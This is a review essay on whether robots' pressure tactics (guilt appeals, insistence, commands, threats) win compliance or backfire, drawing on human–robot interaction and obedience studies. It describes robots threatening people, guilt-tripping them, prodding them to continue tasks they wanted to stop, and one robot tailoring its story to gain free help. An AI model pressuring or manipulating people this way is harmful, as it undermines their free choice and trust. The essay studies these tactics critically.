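# Pressure, guilt and threats from robots: when they win compliance and when they backfire

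## The tactics robots use and how their effects are measured

Robots in stations, hospitals and homes sometimes have to ask people to move a suitcase, take a pill or leave the kitchen. Researchers in human–robot interaction study how the wording of such a request changes the response. They measure compliance, which means doing what the robot asked whether or not one agrees with it, and what people think of the robot afterwards. A tactic can improve one of these and worsen the other.

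A traveller in a train station corridor is loading several suitcases into a locker, and her luggage blocks a cleaning robot's path. One of them will have to wait. Babel, Kraus and Baumann (2021), in *Development and Testing of Psychological Conflict Resolution Strategies for Assertive Robots*, used this scene to compare fifteen tactics online. The reason, thanks, command and threat in the table come from their study; the other lines are made up for illustration.

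| Tactic | What the robot does | Sample line |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral request | Asks and adds nothing | "Please move your suitcases." |
| Reason | Explains why it is asking | "Please clear the way, as I have to clean here." |
| Praise or thanks | Rewards the person in words | "Please clear the way. Thanks a lot!" |
| Emotional appeal | Works through feeling | "It would make me happy if you moved your suitcases." |
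| Guilt appeal | Implies that refusing would wrong or hurt someone | "If you stay there, I will get the blame for the dirty floor." |
| Insistence | Repeats the demand after the person hesitates or refuses | "Please move your suitcases," again, after she has said no |
| Command | Gives an order with no stated penalty | "Step aside!" |
| Threat | Announces a bad consequence for refusing | "Please clear the way for me, otherwise I have to call the security service!" |

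Guilt appeals, insistence, commands and threats are pressure tactics because they make refusal unpleasant or give it bad consequences. A guilt appeal is also a kind of emotional appeal, and it can be hard to tell from a milder plea. Babel and colleagues had their robot describe itself as "just a poor cleaner who has to do its job" and classed this as a positive tactic meant to evoke empathy, but a traveller in a hurry might well hear it as a reproach. Since labels differ from one experiment to the next, the robot's actual words matter more than the name of the tactic.

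### Persuasion, manipulation and coercion

Philosophers and psychologists often classify influence by how much choice it leaves people. Persuasion gives them a reason to consider and leaves them free to refuse. Coercion removes the choice or attaches a penalty so severe that nobody could reasonably be expected to refuse. Manipulation lies between the two. The robot's reason is plainly persuasion, and its threat to call security is at least an attempt at coercion, but guilt is harder to classify. Muir, Dewdney and colleagues (2025), in *Social Influence across conversational contexts*, give the example of a friend who gets you to go to the pub, though you can't afford it, by implying that staying home would make you a bad friend. One could call that skilful persuasion, manipulation or coercion.

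Philosophers disagree about what manipulation is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) groups the main accounts into three families. In the first, manipulation bypasses reason, typically by staying hidden. Guilt trips fit this account poorly because the target usually knows exactly what the other person wants. The second treats manipulation as trickery, which includes tricking people into emotions that don't suit the situation. On this account, a guilt trip manipulates by producing inappropriate or excessive guilt. The third treats manipulation as pressure that falls short of coercion, and guilt trips easily qualify because they make refusing unpleasant. However, making someone feel guilty about something seriously wrong they are about to do may not be manipulation at all.

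Under the trickery account, the content of the station robot's appeal is decisive. If the robot says that elderly passengers will slip on the dirty floor, some guilt is fitting, because they might. If it says that refusal will make it sad, the guilt rests on a falsehood, because the robot cannot be sad. Under the pressure account, this difference doesn't matter, because both appeals make it harder to refuse.

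Muir and colleagues also asked 164 people in the UK where they draw these boundaries. Participants imagined someone talking them into an unwelcome act, such as handing over money or stealing from an employer, and rated 40 techniques on a scale where 1 meant persuasion, 4 manipulation and 7 coercion. Logical reasons averaged 1.92. Emotional pleas (3.63) and praise (3.64) fell just below the manipulation mark, persistence (4.17) and guilt (4.49) just above it, and forcefulness (6.44) and threats (6.60) near the top of the scale. In a statistical analysis, the individual ratings fitted two clusters better than three, one for persuasion and one combining manipulation and coercion. Participants treated guilt as harsher than emotional appeals in general. Guilt fell mostly into the combined cluster, by 130 ratings to 30, while emotional pleas split too evenly to belong to either, with 86 ratings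 in the persuasion cluster and 71 in the other.

Participants also rated the intentions behind guilt and threats as less hidden than those behind being friendly and helpful. On a scale where higher scores meant better-hidden intentions, guilt scored 3.13 and threats 1.71, compared with 5.06 for being friendly and helpful. This is the reverse of what we would expect from the hidden-influence account of manipulation. However, participants were judging a human persuader with selfish and sometimes criminal aims, and people may well be more lenient towards a robot that is trying to mop a floor.

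### Psychological reactance

The best-known explanation of why pressure might fail is psychological reactance, the anger and counter-arguing that arise when people feel their freedom to choose is threatened. The psychologist Jack Brehm proposed the theory in 1966. *Don't Tread on Me* (Rosenberg, Coulson and colleagues, 2026) describes the process in four steps, and the traveller at the locker can go through all of them.

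The passenger must first believe that she is free to finish with her luggage before she moves, and feel able to use that freedom. If she thinks station rules require passengers to make way for cleaners, she has no such freedom for the robot to threaten.

The order "Step aside!" then threatens her freedom by limiting it without removing it, whereas a robot that shoved the suitcases out of the way would eliminate it. Stronger wording makes a stronger threat, and experimenters commonly compare messages that use "must" and "should" with messages that use "perhaps" and "maybe". Kindness can also threaten freedom when it comes with pressure to return a favour. In a kitchen version of their scene, Babel and colleagues had the robot thank people for leaving before they had agreed to go, and labelled this thanks dominant.

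The third step is the reaction itself. She feels irritated and starts to argue in her head that she was here first and the robot could go round. *Understanding Psychological Reactance* (Steindl, Jonas and colleagues, 2015) describes how the communication researchers James Dillard and Lijiang Shen compared four statistical models of this state. The model that fitted best treated anger and negative thoughts as a single blend, and a later review of 20 studies came to the same result. In other experiments the paper reviews, people imagined that someone had barred them from viewing a flat they might have rented. Their heart rate rose at once if the restriction seemed illegitimate, and rose later if they heard good grounds for it. A reason may therefore delay reactance without preventing it.

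Last, she tries to get the freedom back. The direct way is to do what the robot is trying to prevent, which here means staying where she is. Psychologists call this a boomerang effect. When the legal drinking age in the United States went up from 18 to 21, for example, college students who were now under age drank more. She can also respond indirectly, by cheering on the next passenger who ignores the robot, or by stepping aside and thinking worse of it. Disparaging the source of a threat is a recognised way of relieving reactance, so a command can provoke plenty of reactance even in someone who obeys it.

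*Message effects on psychological reactance*, a 2025 meta-analysis of 33 studies, found that freedom-threatening language correlated with anger at .21 and with negative thoughts at .17. Anger and negative thoughts were in turn associated with less persuasion (−.23 and −.18). A correlation of .21 accounts for about 4 per cent of the variation between people, so forceful wording makes resistance more likely but far from certain. *Words that trigger* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2025) combined 35 health-message studies with 10,658 participants and found results broadly in line with the theory, though these varied widely from study to study.

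One of those differences, how certain a restriction is to take effect, may matter a good deal for robots. Steindl and colleagues report research in which people rationalised a restriction that was certain to take effect and reacted against one that might not. A cleaning robot can seldom enforce an order, and its threat to call security is uncertain if the traveller doubts that anyone will come.

### Why people respond socially to machines

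A chance obstacle can set off reactance without another person being involved, but guilt and gratitude do seem to require somebody to feel guilty or grateful towards. In the 1990s Clifford Nass and his co-workers showed that people apply social rules to computers. Users rated a computer more kindly when it asked for the rating itself than when a different computer or a paper form did, much as one is polite to a teacher who asks how the lesson went. Researchers call this idea "computers are social actors" (CASA), or the media equation. The usual explanation is that cues such as a voice or a conversational reply trigger habits that people learned with other people, even if they don't believe that the machine has feelings. Heyselaar (2023) argues in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* that the effect has lapsed for desktop computers, where Nass first found it. A robot that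 talks and drives up to someone's feet offers far more social cues than a desktop computer. Babel and colleagues based their case for giving robots human negotiating tactics on the media equation, but noted that people still rank a robot below a human being.

### What the studies measure

The most direct measure is observed compliance, where the experimenter counts how many people move. Many studies instead record stated intention, or what people say they would do in an imagined scene. Babel and colleagues offered four answers: getting out of the way immediately, getting out of the way, doing so after finishing one's own task, or not at all. A traveller who chose the third answer would say she had cooperated, but the cleaning company might not count it as compliance because its robot would stand idle until she finished.

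Stated intentions can also mislead because people are poor judges of their own resistance. Muir and colleagues' respondents rated threats 2.70 out of 7 for how well they would work on them, compared with 3.16 for guilt and 4.17 for logical reasons. The researchers contrast the low scores for threats and guilt with the success of real scams and suggest that people may underestimate how easily others can influence them. They also cite an earlier meta-analysis that found a correlation of .42 between perceived and actual effectiveness. Such ratings are therefore informative, but they can't replace counting how many people complied.

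Researchers measure most other effects with questionnaires. Trust is how far people say they would rely on the robot, and acceptance is how far they approve of its behaviour. These can differ, since a passenger may rely on a robot to clean the floor properly but object to being ordered about by it. Perceived manipulation is how far people judge that the robot tried to influence them unfairly, and questionnaires measure this imprecisely. *Reactance to Social Authority in a Sugar Reduction Informational Video*, a trial with 4,013 participants, used a standard four-item scale for threats to freedom, with one item on whether the message tried to manipulate the viewer and another on whether it tried to pressure them. Averaging the four items hides the difference between feeling manipulated and feeling pressured.

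Later use, meaning whether people keep the robot, return to it or switch it off, may matter most to whoever paid for it, but it takes a long time to observe. Babel and colleagues regard trust and acceptance as preconditions for use. This is plausible, but only a follow-up can show whether lower ratings lead people to stop using the robot.

None of these measures means much without a neutral request for comparison. In Babel and colleagues' station scene, the baseline robot drove up, stopped and waited in silence. If more people comply with a command than with silence, the reason may be the command itself, or people may simply have learned what the robot wanted. In an earlier study that they cite, few people helped a robot, and participants explained that they had not understood its behaviour. Babel and colleagues' kitchen scene had a better baseline, a robot that said it would like to continue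 vacuuming. Another tactic repeated the same sentence three times, so any difference from the baseline comes from repetition alone. Even a neutral request is only relatively neutral. Muir and colleagues' respondents placed "make a request" at 3.52 on average, not far from manipulation, and disagreed about it more than about any other technique.

### Two senses of backfire

A tactic backfires when it does worse than a neutral request on a specified measure, which may be compliance, trust, acceptance or later use. In an invented example, a cleaning robot tries to get three groups of 100 travellers to move. After a neutral request 60 of them move, and after a threat only 50 do, so the threat backfires on compliance. A guilt appeal gets 70 to move but backfires on trust, which averages 4 on a 7-point scale, compared with 5 after the neutral request.

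The threat backfired, since fewer people complied with it than with a plain request. The guilt appeal raised compliance but lowered trust. Without the neutral group, an experimenter would see only that 20 more people complied with the guilt appeal than with the threat, and could not tell that half of this gap came from guilt raising compliance and half from the threat lowering it.

Whether the guilt appeal was worth using depends on how people respond to later requests. Suppose the same travellers meet the robot again a week later. Neutral requests would get 60 people to move each time, or 120 in all. The guilt appeal gets 70 to move the first time, so if lost trust reduces the second number below 50, the robot gets less cooperation overall than it would have with neutral requests.

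The invented numbers also show why experiments detect a loss of trust more easily than a loss of compliance. With 100 people in each group, the difference between 60 and 50 per cent has a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4/100 + 0.5 × 0.5/100), or about 7 percentage points. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the threat's effect therefore runs from 4 points better than the neutral request to 24 points worse, so the experiment could not rule out that the threat made no difference. The ten-point gain from guilt is just as uncertain. If individual trust ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5, the one-point drop in trust has a standard error of about 0.2, and chance would almost never produce a drop that large. An experimenter would need nearly 400 people in each group to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a ten-point change in compliance. In Babel and colleagues' station study, an average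 of twenty people rated each tactic.

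## The view that pressure makes people resist a robot

On this view, a robot that pressures people gets less compliance than one that simply asks, and it also loses trust. Defenders argue that forceful wording makes people angry and that an order from a robot violates the expectation that people rank above machines. They can add that even a gentle emotional appeal may put off people whose opinions are based on reasons rather than feelings.

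### Forceful advice about a washing machine

Roubroeks, Ham and Midden (2010), in *The Dominant Robot*, had people program a washing machine while a robot gave them advice. Some heard mild advice, and others heard forceful phrases such as "You have to set". The robot also expressed a goal that either matched or conflicted with the participant's own. For instance, someone who wants spotless towels may choose a hotter wash than a robot with the goal of saving electricity would recommend.

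People reported more reactance after the forceful advice, and they were angriest when the forceful robot also had a conflicting goal. This fits the theory, because an order to do what you already planned to do takes away little freedom. Forceful advice also led to more "restoration", the theory's term for attempts to regain a threatened freedom. Reactance accounted for part of this effect, in that forceful advice went with more reactance, and more reactance went with more restoration. However, the experimenters could randomly assign the wording but not the anger, so something else, such as a dislike of taking advice, may have increased both anger and restoration.

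In 2011 the same team published an online follow-up. Participants read advice on saving energy with a washing machine, presented as text alone, with a picture of a robot, or with a short film clip of the robot. Those who saw the robot reported more reactance than those who read only the text, and controlling language again increased reactance. These results suggest that a robot that orders people about will annoy them more than a sign with the same words, but this may not hold generally. *Polite But Boring?* (Cox, Wester and van Berkel, 2026) cites an experiment on dietary advice in which commanding language provoked more reactance as text than it did from a robot with non-verbal cues.

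### Orders from a servant

People may resist a robot's commands because they think it lacks the rank to give them. *The Human Behind the Robot* (Babel, Hock and colleagues, 2024) argues that people commonly see robots as subordinate servants, while commands belong to those with higher social power. In the same way, a shop assistant who takes orders from the manager may well resent them from a trainee. If people resisted an order because it limited their freedom, they should resist it from a human cleaner too, but if rank is the reason, they should mind it more from a robot. The paper cites research in which people said they would rather comply with a command from a human.

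There is good evidence that people rank robots low. In *A Robot Jumping the Queue*, Babel, Welsch and colleagues (2024) showed 335 people videos of a humanoid robot delivering food and asked what social role they would give it. Of these, 41 per cent chose machine, 30 per cent assistant, 16 per cent tool and 12 per cent servant, while two people chose colleague.

Lumer and Buschmeier (2022), in *Perception of Power and Distance in Human-Human and Human-Robot Role-Based Relations*, measured rank more directly. They described pairs of characters to 88 German speakers, who used a slider to rate how much authority one had over the other. Half rated pairs of humans, and half rated a human paired with a robot. Raters gave a human significantly more authority over a robot colleague than over a human colleague. The difference was not significant when the human or robot was a parking inspector or controlled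 admission to a restaurant, and raters gave people little authority over either one in those roles. With only 44 raters in each group, the study could have missed a modest difference, but it suggests that a robot's rank comes partly from its job, and that people might accept orders from a robot parking inspector that they would not accept from a robot assistant.

Results from Babel and colleagues' 2021 station and kitchen scenes support the same conclusion. Participants rated who had the power in each encounter. At the station, those who thought the robot had more power were more willing to comply with commands, threats and other negative tactics (a correlation of .61). In the kitchen, those who thought the robot had more power were less willing (−.44). The researchers' explanation is that the station robot represents a cleaning company and the traveller is only a guest there, whereas at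 home the robot is a servant and its owner is in charge.

But rank does not explain why pressure in particular should fail. About 41 per cent of participants at the station said they would move when the robot used a negative tactic, compared with about 26 per cent in the kitchen. The gap was larger for polite tactics. At the station, 86 per cent said they would move after an apology or thanks, while the average for positive tactics in the kitchen was about 46 per cent. The two scenes had different participants and tasks, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that people are less willing to make way for a robot at home, however it asks.

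### Emotional appeals to people with reasons

Psychologists who study persuasion have proposed a "matching hypothesis" that emotional appeals work better on opinions based on feelings, and arguments work better on opinions based on reasons. In *Would you trust a robot with your mental health?*, Alam, Johnston and colleagues (2021) asked whether a robot's emotional appeal would backfire on people whose opinions were based on reasons.

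The 115 participants, recruited online, first said what they thought of robot psychologists. The first author classed about 70 per cent of the answers as based on feeling and the rest as based on reasons, such as a list of advantages and drawbacks. Each participant then watched one of two videos in which Pepper, a humanoid robot, made its case for becoming a therapist. In the emotional version, Pepper told the story of Lisa, a severely depressed patient who had lost her baby, and ended by saying that it "cannot let anyone suffer through this terrible agony". In the logical version, it gave four reasons, including that it could detect depression from ordinary conversation and that a patient's mood would not affect it.

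Participants rated robot psychologists before and after the video on four scales from −3 to +3, for a total between −12 and +12. Alam and colleagues analysed the people whose ratings fell separately from everyone else. Among people with reasoned opinions whose ratings fell, the average drop was 7.11 points after the emotional appeal and 3.25 after the logical one. Among people with feeling-based opinions whose ratings did not fall, the average gain was 5.29 points after the emotional appeal and 2.20 after the logical one.

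The comparison of drops in ratings covers only 17 people and leaves out everyone with a reasoned opinion whose rating stayed the same or rose. We can include them because the scores are whole numbers, so the published averages imply the size of each group. Sixteen people with reasoned opinions saw the emotional appeal, and their ratings fell by 3.7 points on average. Eighteen saw the logical appeal, and their average did not change. The difference has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so it is probably not due to chance, but 34 people is a small sample for a general claim.

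It is also unclear how much of the difference was due to emotion. The emotional video used an Indian-accented voice and the logical one a British-accented voice, because earlier tests suggested that the Indian accent made the story more moving. The story also offers very little evidence that a robot can treat anybody. People who had been weighing the advantages and drawbacks might have lost confidence because Pepper had a chance to answer the drawbacks and told a sad story instead. They would then be reacting to the missing argument, and adding a good one to the same story might prevent the loss of confidence.

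The experiment also had no neutral message. Ratings fell by about 1.2 points over the whole sample, so Pepper's case for itself put people off on average, whichever way it was made. Participants only gave an opinion, which the researchers treated as a measure of trust. They didn't have to do anything for the robot, so the result is only weak evidence about compliance.

### Whether angry people refuse

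Babel and colleagues raise two objections to the washing-machine experiment. First, they regard "You have to set" as a command, not a threat, because it announces no bad consequence. The experiment is therefore evidence about how people respond to commands, not to a robot that says it will call security. The confusion arises partly because reactance researchers call any wording "threatening" if it endangers a freedom. Second, the 2010 paper did not report how compliance rates compared after forceful and mild advice. The restoration result doesn't show this either, because people can restore a freedom indirectly while doing what the robot says.

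Boos, Herzog and colleagues (2022), in *A Compliance–Reactance Framework for Evaluating Human-Robot Interaction*, explain why this matters. They distinguish reactance as behaviour from reactance as a feeling. In behaviour, reactance means that people are less likely to take a necessary action when the robot signals for it than when it gives no signal:

P(action | signal) < P(action | no signal)

People can refuse a robot's request without feeling angry, or comply despite their anger. For example, one traveller may calmly decline to move because her train leaves in two minutes, while another may move at once and be furious about it. Researchers can only learn about the anger by asking people.

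Some experiments do find that pressure both provokes reactance and makes people less willing to comply. Cox and colleagues asked 158 people to imagine, for example, that they were thinking of having a burger, fries and a coke. A chatbot then replied either bluntly ("You should not eat...") or politely ("have you considered..."). The blunt chatbot provoked more reactance and left people less inclined to follow its advice. A third chatbot, which seemed to let its disapproval slip and then corrected itself, also provoked reactance but was more persuasive than the blunt one. The study measured only stated intentions, in imagined scenes with a text chatbot.

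The food-delivery experiment fits this view less well. The robot and the participant both needed a small lift, and the robot said either "Would you please let me go first?" or "Let me go first!" The command led to more reactance and less trust and acceptance than the polite request. Yet in two of the three groups that heard the command, significantly more people said they would let the robot go first than when it had said nothing. Silence is a weak baseline, however, and the robot also gave a reason after its command, saying that the food would get cold.

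Boos and colleagues also describe an experiment in which a robot recommended one of two charities for a donation. Neither reactance nor compliance predicted whether people wanted to use the robot again. The suggested explanation was that participants had no reason to prefer either charity, so they may have gone along with the robot without caring much about it.

A defender of this view can add that a task in which people don't mind either way is a poor test for resistance, because anger in the washing-machine experiment was highest when the robot's goal conflicted with the participant's. The defender could also argue that people may take their freedom back later. In the kitchen scene, nine participants wrote that they would respond to a negative tactic by switching the robot off, which would prevent any further compliance.

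The point about conflicting goals is a good one, and it means experiments need to give people something to lose. The point about later resistance risks making the view untestable. If refusal counts as direct restoration and resentful obedience counts as indirect restoration, the view fits whatever people do. Its supporters need to specify beforehand which measure will fall, compared with what, and when. They should also expect modest effects, since anger was only weakly related to persuasion in the meta-analysis of freedom-threatening messages.

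### Predictions for threats, guilt and insistence

On this view, threats should do worst, because they limit freedom more openly than any other tactic and imply a right to punish that people may not think a robot has. *Studying the Effects of Robot Intervention on School Shooters in Virtual Reality* (2025) cites research by Jois and Wagner, who found that people were less likely to comply with punishments when a robot administered them. The view predicts that a threat will get less compliance and less trust than a neutral request. The loss should be largest where people have plans of their own and the robot ranks as a servant, and smaller where the robot has an official role. The same paper cites a study in which coercive language from a robot got more compliance than the offer of a reward. If that result is typical, the view is wrong about compliance, even if it is right about trust.

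The arguments lead to different predictions about guilt. Guilt should cause reactance if people notice the pressure, and Muir and colleagues' respondents did think that guilt-trippers hide their intentions less than people who are merely being friendly. Under the matching hypothesis, guilt should backfire only with people who have reasons for refusing. A robot that says how worried it is should put off a patient who has stopped taking a pill because of its side effects, but it might persuade one who just can't be bothered. The robot's rank could make guilt more or less effective, since a humble plea suits a servant and a reproach does not.

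Emotional pressure from a machine may provoke very little of the resistance that this view assumes. In *Emotional Expression in Persuasion by Quadruped Virtual Agents* (2026), four-legged virtual agents tried to influence people in tasks such as throwing away rubbish and using a smartphone. Average reactance was between 1.81 and 2.88 on a 7-point scale and did not differ significantly with how the agents behaved. If guilt appeals provoke as little reactance as this, reactance can't explain any backfiring.

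If pressure makes people resist, insistence should show it most clearly. Each repetition challenges the freedom a person has already used by saying no, so compliance should fall and anger should rise as the robot goes on. The kitchen study comes close to testing this, because one of its tactics was the baseline request said three times. Participants gave the repeated request the lowest possible category of emotional rating, and it was one of the two tactics that frightened them most. But they were more willing to leave the kitchen for it than for the single request. Only about 32 people rated each tactic, so the difference could be due to chance. The robot also repeated itself without waiting for an answer, and a person who has actually refused may resist more.

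## The view that people give in to a pushing robot even when they object

In obedience experiments, many people who refuse to continue a task, often out loud, carry on after a robot pushes them to. Those who hold this view conclude that pressure from a robot works even on people who resent it and tell the robot so.

The main advantage of these studies is that they record what people do, whereas much of the evidence for resistance consists of irritation ratings and stated intentions. *Why resisting social pressure is harder than you think* (2025) describes an Ohio State University study in which more than 400 adults predicted how they and others would behave in an imagined experiment with electric shocks, and underestimated how far they themselves would obey.

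### How an obedience experiment works

The psychologist Stanley Milgram devised the method in the 1960s. He had volunteers give another person what they believed were increasingly strong electric shocks. Whenever a volunteer hesitated, an experimenter gave the next in a fixed series of prods, scripted sentences that told the volunteer more and more firmly to continue. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) combined 21 versions of the experiment and found that 43.6 per cent of the 740 volunteers went on to the maximum of 450 volts. The share depended on, among other things, how directive and legitimate the experimenter was and how far he was from the volunteer.

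In robot studies, researchers often replace the shocks with a task so dull that most people will want to stop. Either a robot or a human delivers the prods, and the researchers count how many people stay to the end. The prods are a form of insistence rather than threats, since they normally begin only after a person has tried to stop and nobody announces a penalty for leaving.

### Renaming files for Jim

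Cormier, Newman and colleagues (2013), in *Would You Do as a Robot Commands?*, had people at the University of Manitoba rename computer files by hand from .jpg to .png, in batches that grew from 10 files to 5,000. In the World Economic Forum's *Can robots be managers, too?* (2014), two of the researchers, James Young and Derek Cormier, write that the team told participants their work would produce data for a machine-learning system. The team also told them three times that they could leave whenever they felt they had given enough. Anyone who didn't leave worked for 80 minutes.

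Half the participants worked under a 27-year-old actor in a lab coat and half under Nao, a humanoid robot 58 centimetres tall with a childlike voice. Both were called Jim. When someone tried to stop, Jim said, "Please continue. We need more data." If the person persisted, Jim replied that there wasn't enough data yet, then that it was "essential" to go on, and finally that "the experiment requires" it. Participants could leave if they still refused after the fourth prod. If someone gave in but later tried to stop again, Jim started again from the first prod.

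Under the human, 86 per cent of participants kept going for the full 80 minutes, compared with 46 per cent under the robot. The researchers had expected people to more or less ignore the robot. The smallest groups of roughly equal size that fit these percentages are 12 out of 14 for the human and 6 out of 13 for the robot. With groups of this size, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the robot would run from about 23 to 71 per cent. A small robot can therefore keep some people at a pointless task, but we have only a rough idea of how many.

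People argued with the robot much as they would with a person. They proposed compromises, reasoned with it and pointed out that they were free to go, and many then went back to renaming files. Some obeyed it even though they thought it might be broken. According to Vice's *A Robot Made Me Do It*, people complained more crudely to the robot than to the man and sometimes swore at it, yet 76 per cent considered it a legitimate authority. Several looked nervous or guilty when it said it was notifying the lead researcher that the experiment was over, and one apologised to it.

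Boos and colleagues separate reactance as a feeling from reactance as behaviour, which allows for someone swearing at a robot and then doing what it wants. This combination counts against any simple version of the first view in which angry people refuse.

However, the experiment doesn't show whether pushing works better than asking. The first prod is a polite request with a reason, and the series restarted after each success, so some people may have stayed for 80 minutes without hearing anything firmer. The design also can't detect one kind of backfire, because the robot pushes people only once they try to leave. Compared with letting them go, a prod can only raise compliance. Testing whether firm prods do worse than polite ones would have required another group in which Jim repeated only the first prod.

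In *Please continue, we need more data* (2016), Geiskkovitch, Seo and colleagues tried other machines in the same role, including a disc-shaped robot like a Roomba vacuum cleaner and a computer server that made sounds and flashed lights. Nao was obeyed to the end by 46 per cent of participants, the disc by 38 per cent and the server by 50 per cent, compared with 86 per cent for the human. *Autonomy, Embodiment, and Obedience to Robots*, by Geiskkovitch, Seo and Young, describes an earlier experiment with these machines in which 44 per cent of the 32 participants obeyed. Participants protested most intensely against the server.

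The groups were so small that the differences between the machines could easily be due to chance. The researchers found no effect of the robot's body, or of whether participants thought it was acting by itself. If a box with lights does as well as a humanoid, the robot's charm can't explain why people kept working. The researchers suggest that obedience may depend more on how much authority people see in the machine.

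### Shocks, slow work and radar images

In *Obedience to robot. Humanoid robot as an experimenter in Milgram paradigm* (Grzyb, Maj and Doliński, 2023), a professor told 20 people, and a robot told another 20, to press a series of ten buttons that supposedly gave a "student" in the next room electric shocks of up to 150 volts. The student was an actor. In each group, 18 people pressed all ten buttons. Science in Poland's *People will do harm when a robot tells them to* reports that the two who defied the professor stopped at buttons 7 and 9, and the two who defied the robot both stopped at button 8.

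This is the only one of these experiments in which a robot matched a human, but it is weaker support for the view than it looks. With only 20 people in each group, the true difference could be almost 20 percentage points in either direction. Nearly everybody also obeys in the ten-button version. In *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner* (Grzyb and Dolinski, 2025), 36 of 40 people pressed all ten switches when a human was in charge. In *Perpetrator as a Potential Victim*, another ten-button experiment with a human, 17 of 20 people in the standard condition pressed every button, and the experimenter needed the prod "Please continue" only twice. If the robot needed to insist as rarely, its 90 per cent obedience rate is evidence that people follow a robot's instructions, but not that they give in after refusing.

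The same team later repeated the file-renaming task in *Comparing obedience and efficiency in tedious task performance* (Maj, Grzyb and colleagues, 2025), and found that 63 per cent of participants obeyed a humanoid robot and 75 per cent obeyed a human. Even with 40 people in each group, the standard error of that 12-point gap would be about 10 points, so the gap might well be chance. The supervisor gave verbal encouragement whenever a participant seemed reluctant, for instance when they paused for more than ten seconds. This is a gentler test than the one in Manitoba, because a person who pauses hasn't refused.

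The way people worked differed more. SWPS University, where the researchers work, reports that participants renamed an average of 224 files under the robot and 355 under the human, and took 82 seconds per file under the robot and 23 under the human. At 82 seconds each, 224 files would take five hours, so a few people who had almost stopped working probably raised the average time per file. A supporter of the first view could call this indirect restoration, in which people keep doing the task but take back some freedom by working slowly. Participants may also just have felt that a robot wasn't really watching.

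Haring, Satterfield and colleagues (2021), in *Robot Authority in Human-Robot Teaming*, found no such loss of effort. Their participants practised spotting hostile vehicles in blurry radar images and could ask to move on to a test whenever they felt ready. The first four times they asked, a coach urged them to keep practising. The coach first said "Please continue with practice," then that their performance could be improved, then that it was adequate but they should continue anyway, and finally that it was "sufficient" but that it was "absolutely essential" to go on. The practice ended at the fifth request.

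In a study of 60 civilians, those with a human coach kept practising for an average of about 21.5 minutes after first asking to stop, while those coached by Nao or a modified Roomba continued for under 10 minutes. In a second study, of 91 US Air Force Academy cadets, the averages were about 28 minutes with a human coach and between 8 and 11 minutes with three robots, including one six feet tall. Military training evidently did little to increase the robots' authority. Some of the civilians talked back to the robot in strong language, but only two of the 40 with a robot coach ignored it completely. Those who complied were as accurate as those with a human coach.

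Ten extra minutes is a considerable effect, given that the civilians had practised for only about nine before they first asked to stop. But they expected a test, and a coach who says your performance could be improved gives you a reason to practise, so some of them may have taken the prods as advice. Haring and colleagues note that a group with no coach would show how long people persist without one.

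### Goading people towards something they want

Robots can also push people without giving orders, for example by telling them they are doing badly. Haring and colleagues cite work by Ham and Midden (2014) in which a robot persuaded people to use less household energy, and negative feedback worked better than praise. Rudeness may also help. In *Is This All You Can Do? Harder!* (Rea, Schneider and Kanda, 2021), 24 people did squats in front of a robot trainer that encouraged them either politely or impolitely. They exercised harder for the impolite robot and felt competitive with it. They found the polite one friendly but sometimes insincere.

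*The robot made me do it* (Hanoch, Arvizzigno and colleagues, 2020) studied how a robot's encouragement affects risk-taking. The 180 students played a computer game in which each key press pumped up a balloon and added a penny to a temporary bank. Players could collect the money at any time, but they lost that balloon's money if it burst first. A third played alone, and a third played beside a Pepper robot that gave the instructions and then stayed silent. For the rest, Pepper made remarks such as "Why did you stop pumping?" whenever they stopped before 50 pumps or burst a balloon.

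Students with the talking robot pumped about 20% more often than those in either other group and burst nearly 40% more balloons. The statistical test for pumps probably overstates how certain the difference in pumping is, because it treats tens of thousands of pumps as separate chance events when they came from only 179 people. The test for earnings avoids this problem. Students with the talking robot earned 16% more than those with the silent one, a gap that chance would produce about 3 times in 100.

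They earned more because the robot was giving good advice. Each balloon was equally likely to burst at any pump from the 1st to the 128th, so the chance that it survived k pumps was (128 − k)/128. A player who always stopped at k pumps would therefore earn on average

k × (128 − k)/128 pence per balloon.

A balloon earns an average of 23 pence at 30 pumps, 30 pence at 50 and a maximum of 32 pence at 64. Timid players were earning less than they could have, so a robot that nagged them to reach 50 was helping them. Its influence still went beyond steering them toward a better payoff. Students who played alone typically pumped about a fifth less after a balloon burst, while those with the talking robot didn't cut back. The nagging also didn't hurt students' opinion of the robot, which they rated 3.40 out of 5, compared with 3.34 for the silent robot.

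In all these cases the robot pushed people towards something that many of them probably wanted already, such as lower energy use, a harder workout or more money. The washing-machine experiment suggests that this matters, because forceful advice angered people most when the robot's goal conflicted with theirs. These studies show that pushing doesn't always backfire, but they provide little evidence about people who object, so support for the view has to come from the obedience experiments.

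### The robot that got nearly 30 per cent more help

The "nearly 30%" figure in *Knowledge Isn't Power* (Berzuk, Corcoran and colleagues, 2025) does not support this view, though it seems to. *Knowledge Isn't Power* argues that people may be unable to give informed consent to dealing with social robots. One of its examples is a robot that "pressured individuals into assisting it for nearly 30% longer" by using a script suited to their cultural background.

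The study they cite is Sanoubari, Seo and colleagues (2019), *Good Robot Design or Machiavellian?*, in which a robot named Sam asked passers-by for help. Sam learned a little about each person's background and changed its story to fit, which won it extra time by making it seem familiar. There is no insistence, order or penalty in the published summary of the experiment, so this wasn't a pressure tactic by the definitions used here. In her thesis on the same experiment, *A Machiavellian robot in the wild* (2018), Sanoubari compares people whose culture the robot matched with people whose culture it mismatched, so some of the difference could come from a mismatched story putting people off.

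Sanoubari and colleagues first saw the result as a success, then wondered whether they had built a manipulative robot, since it changed its story to get free labour. The worry is reasonable, but it concerns influence that people don't notice, and the people who argued with Jim knew exactly what the robot was doing.

### Obeying the robot or the university

The most serious objection to the obedience experiments is that participants may have been obeying the researchers, who recruited them, explained why the work was needed and introduced the robot as the one in charge. The Manitoba researchers acknowledge, in passages of their paper quoted in UM Today's *Aye, robot* (2014), that people may shift authority from the robot to a person. The participant who apologised to Jim begged Jim not to tell "him", meaning the lead researcher. Haring and colleagues likewise call the experimenter the "true"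 authority in their study and say the coach's authority was merely delegated.

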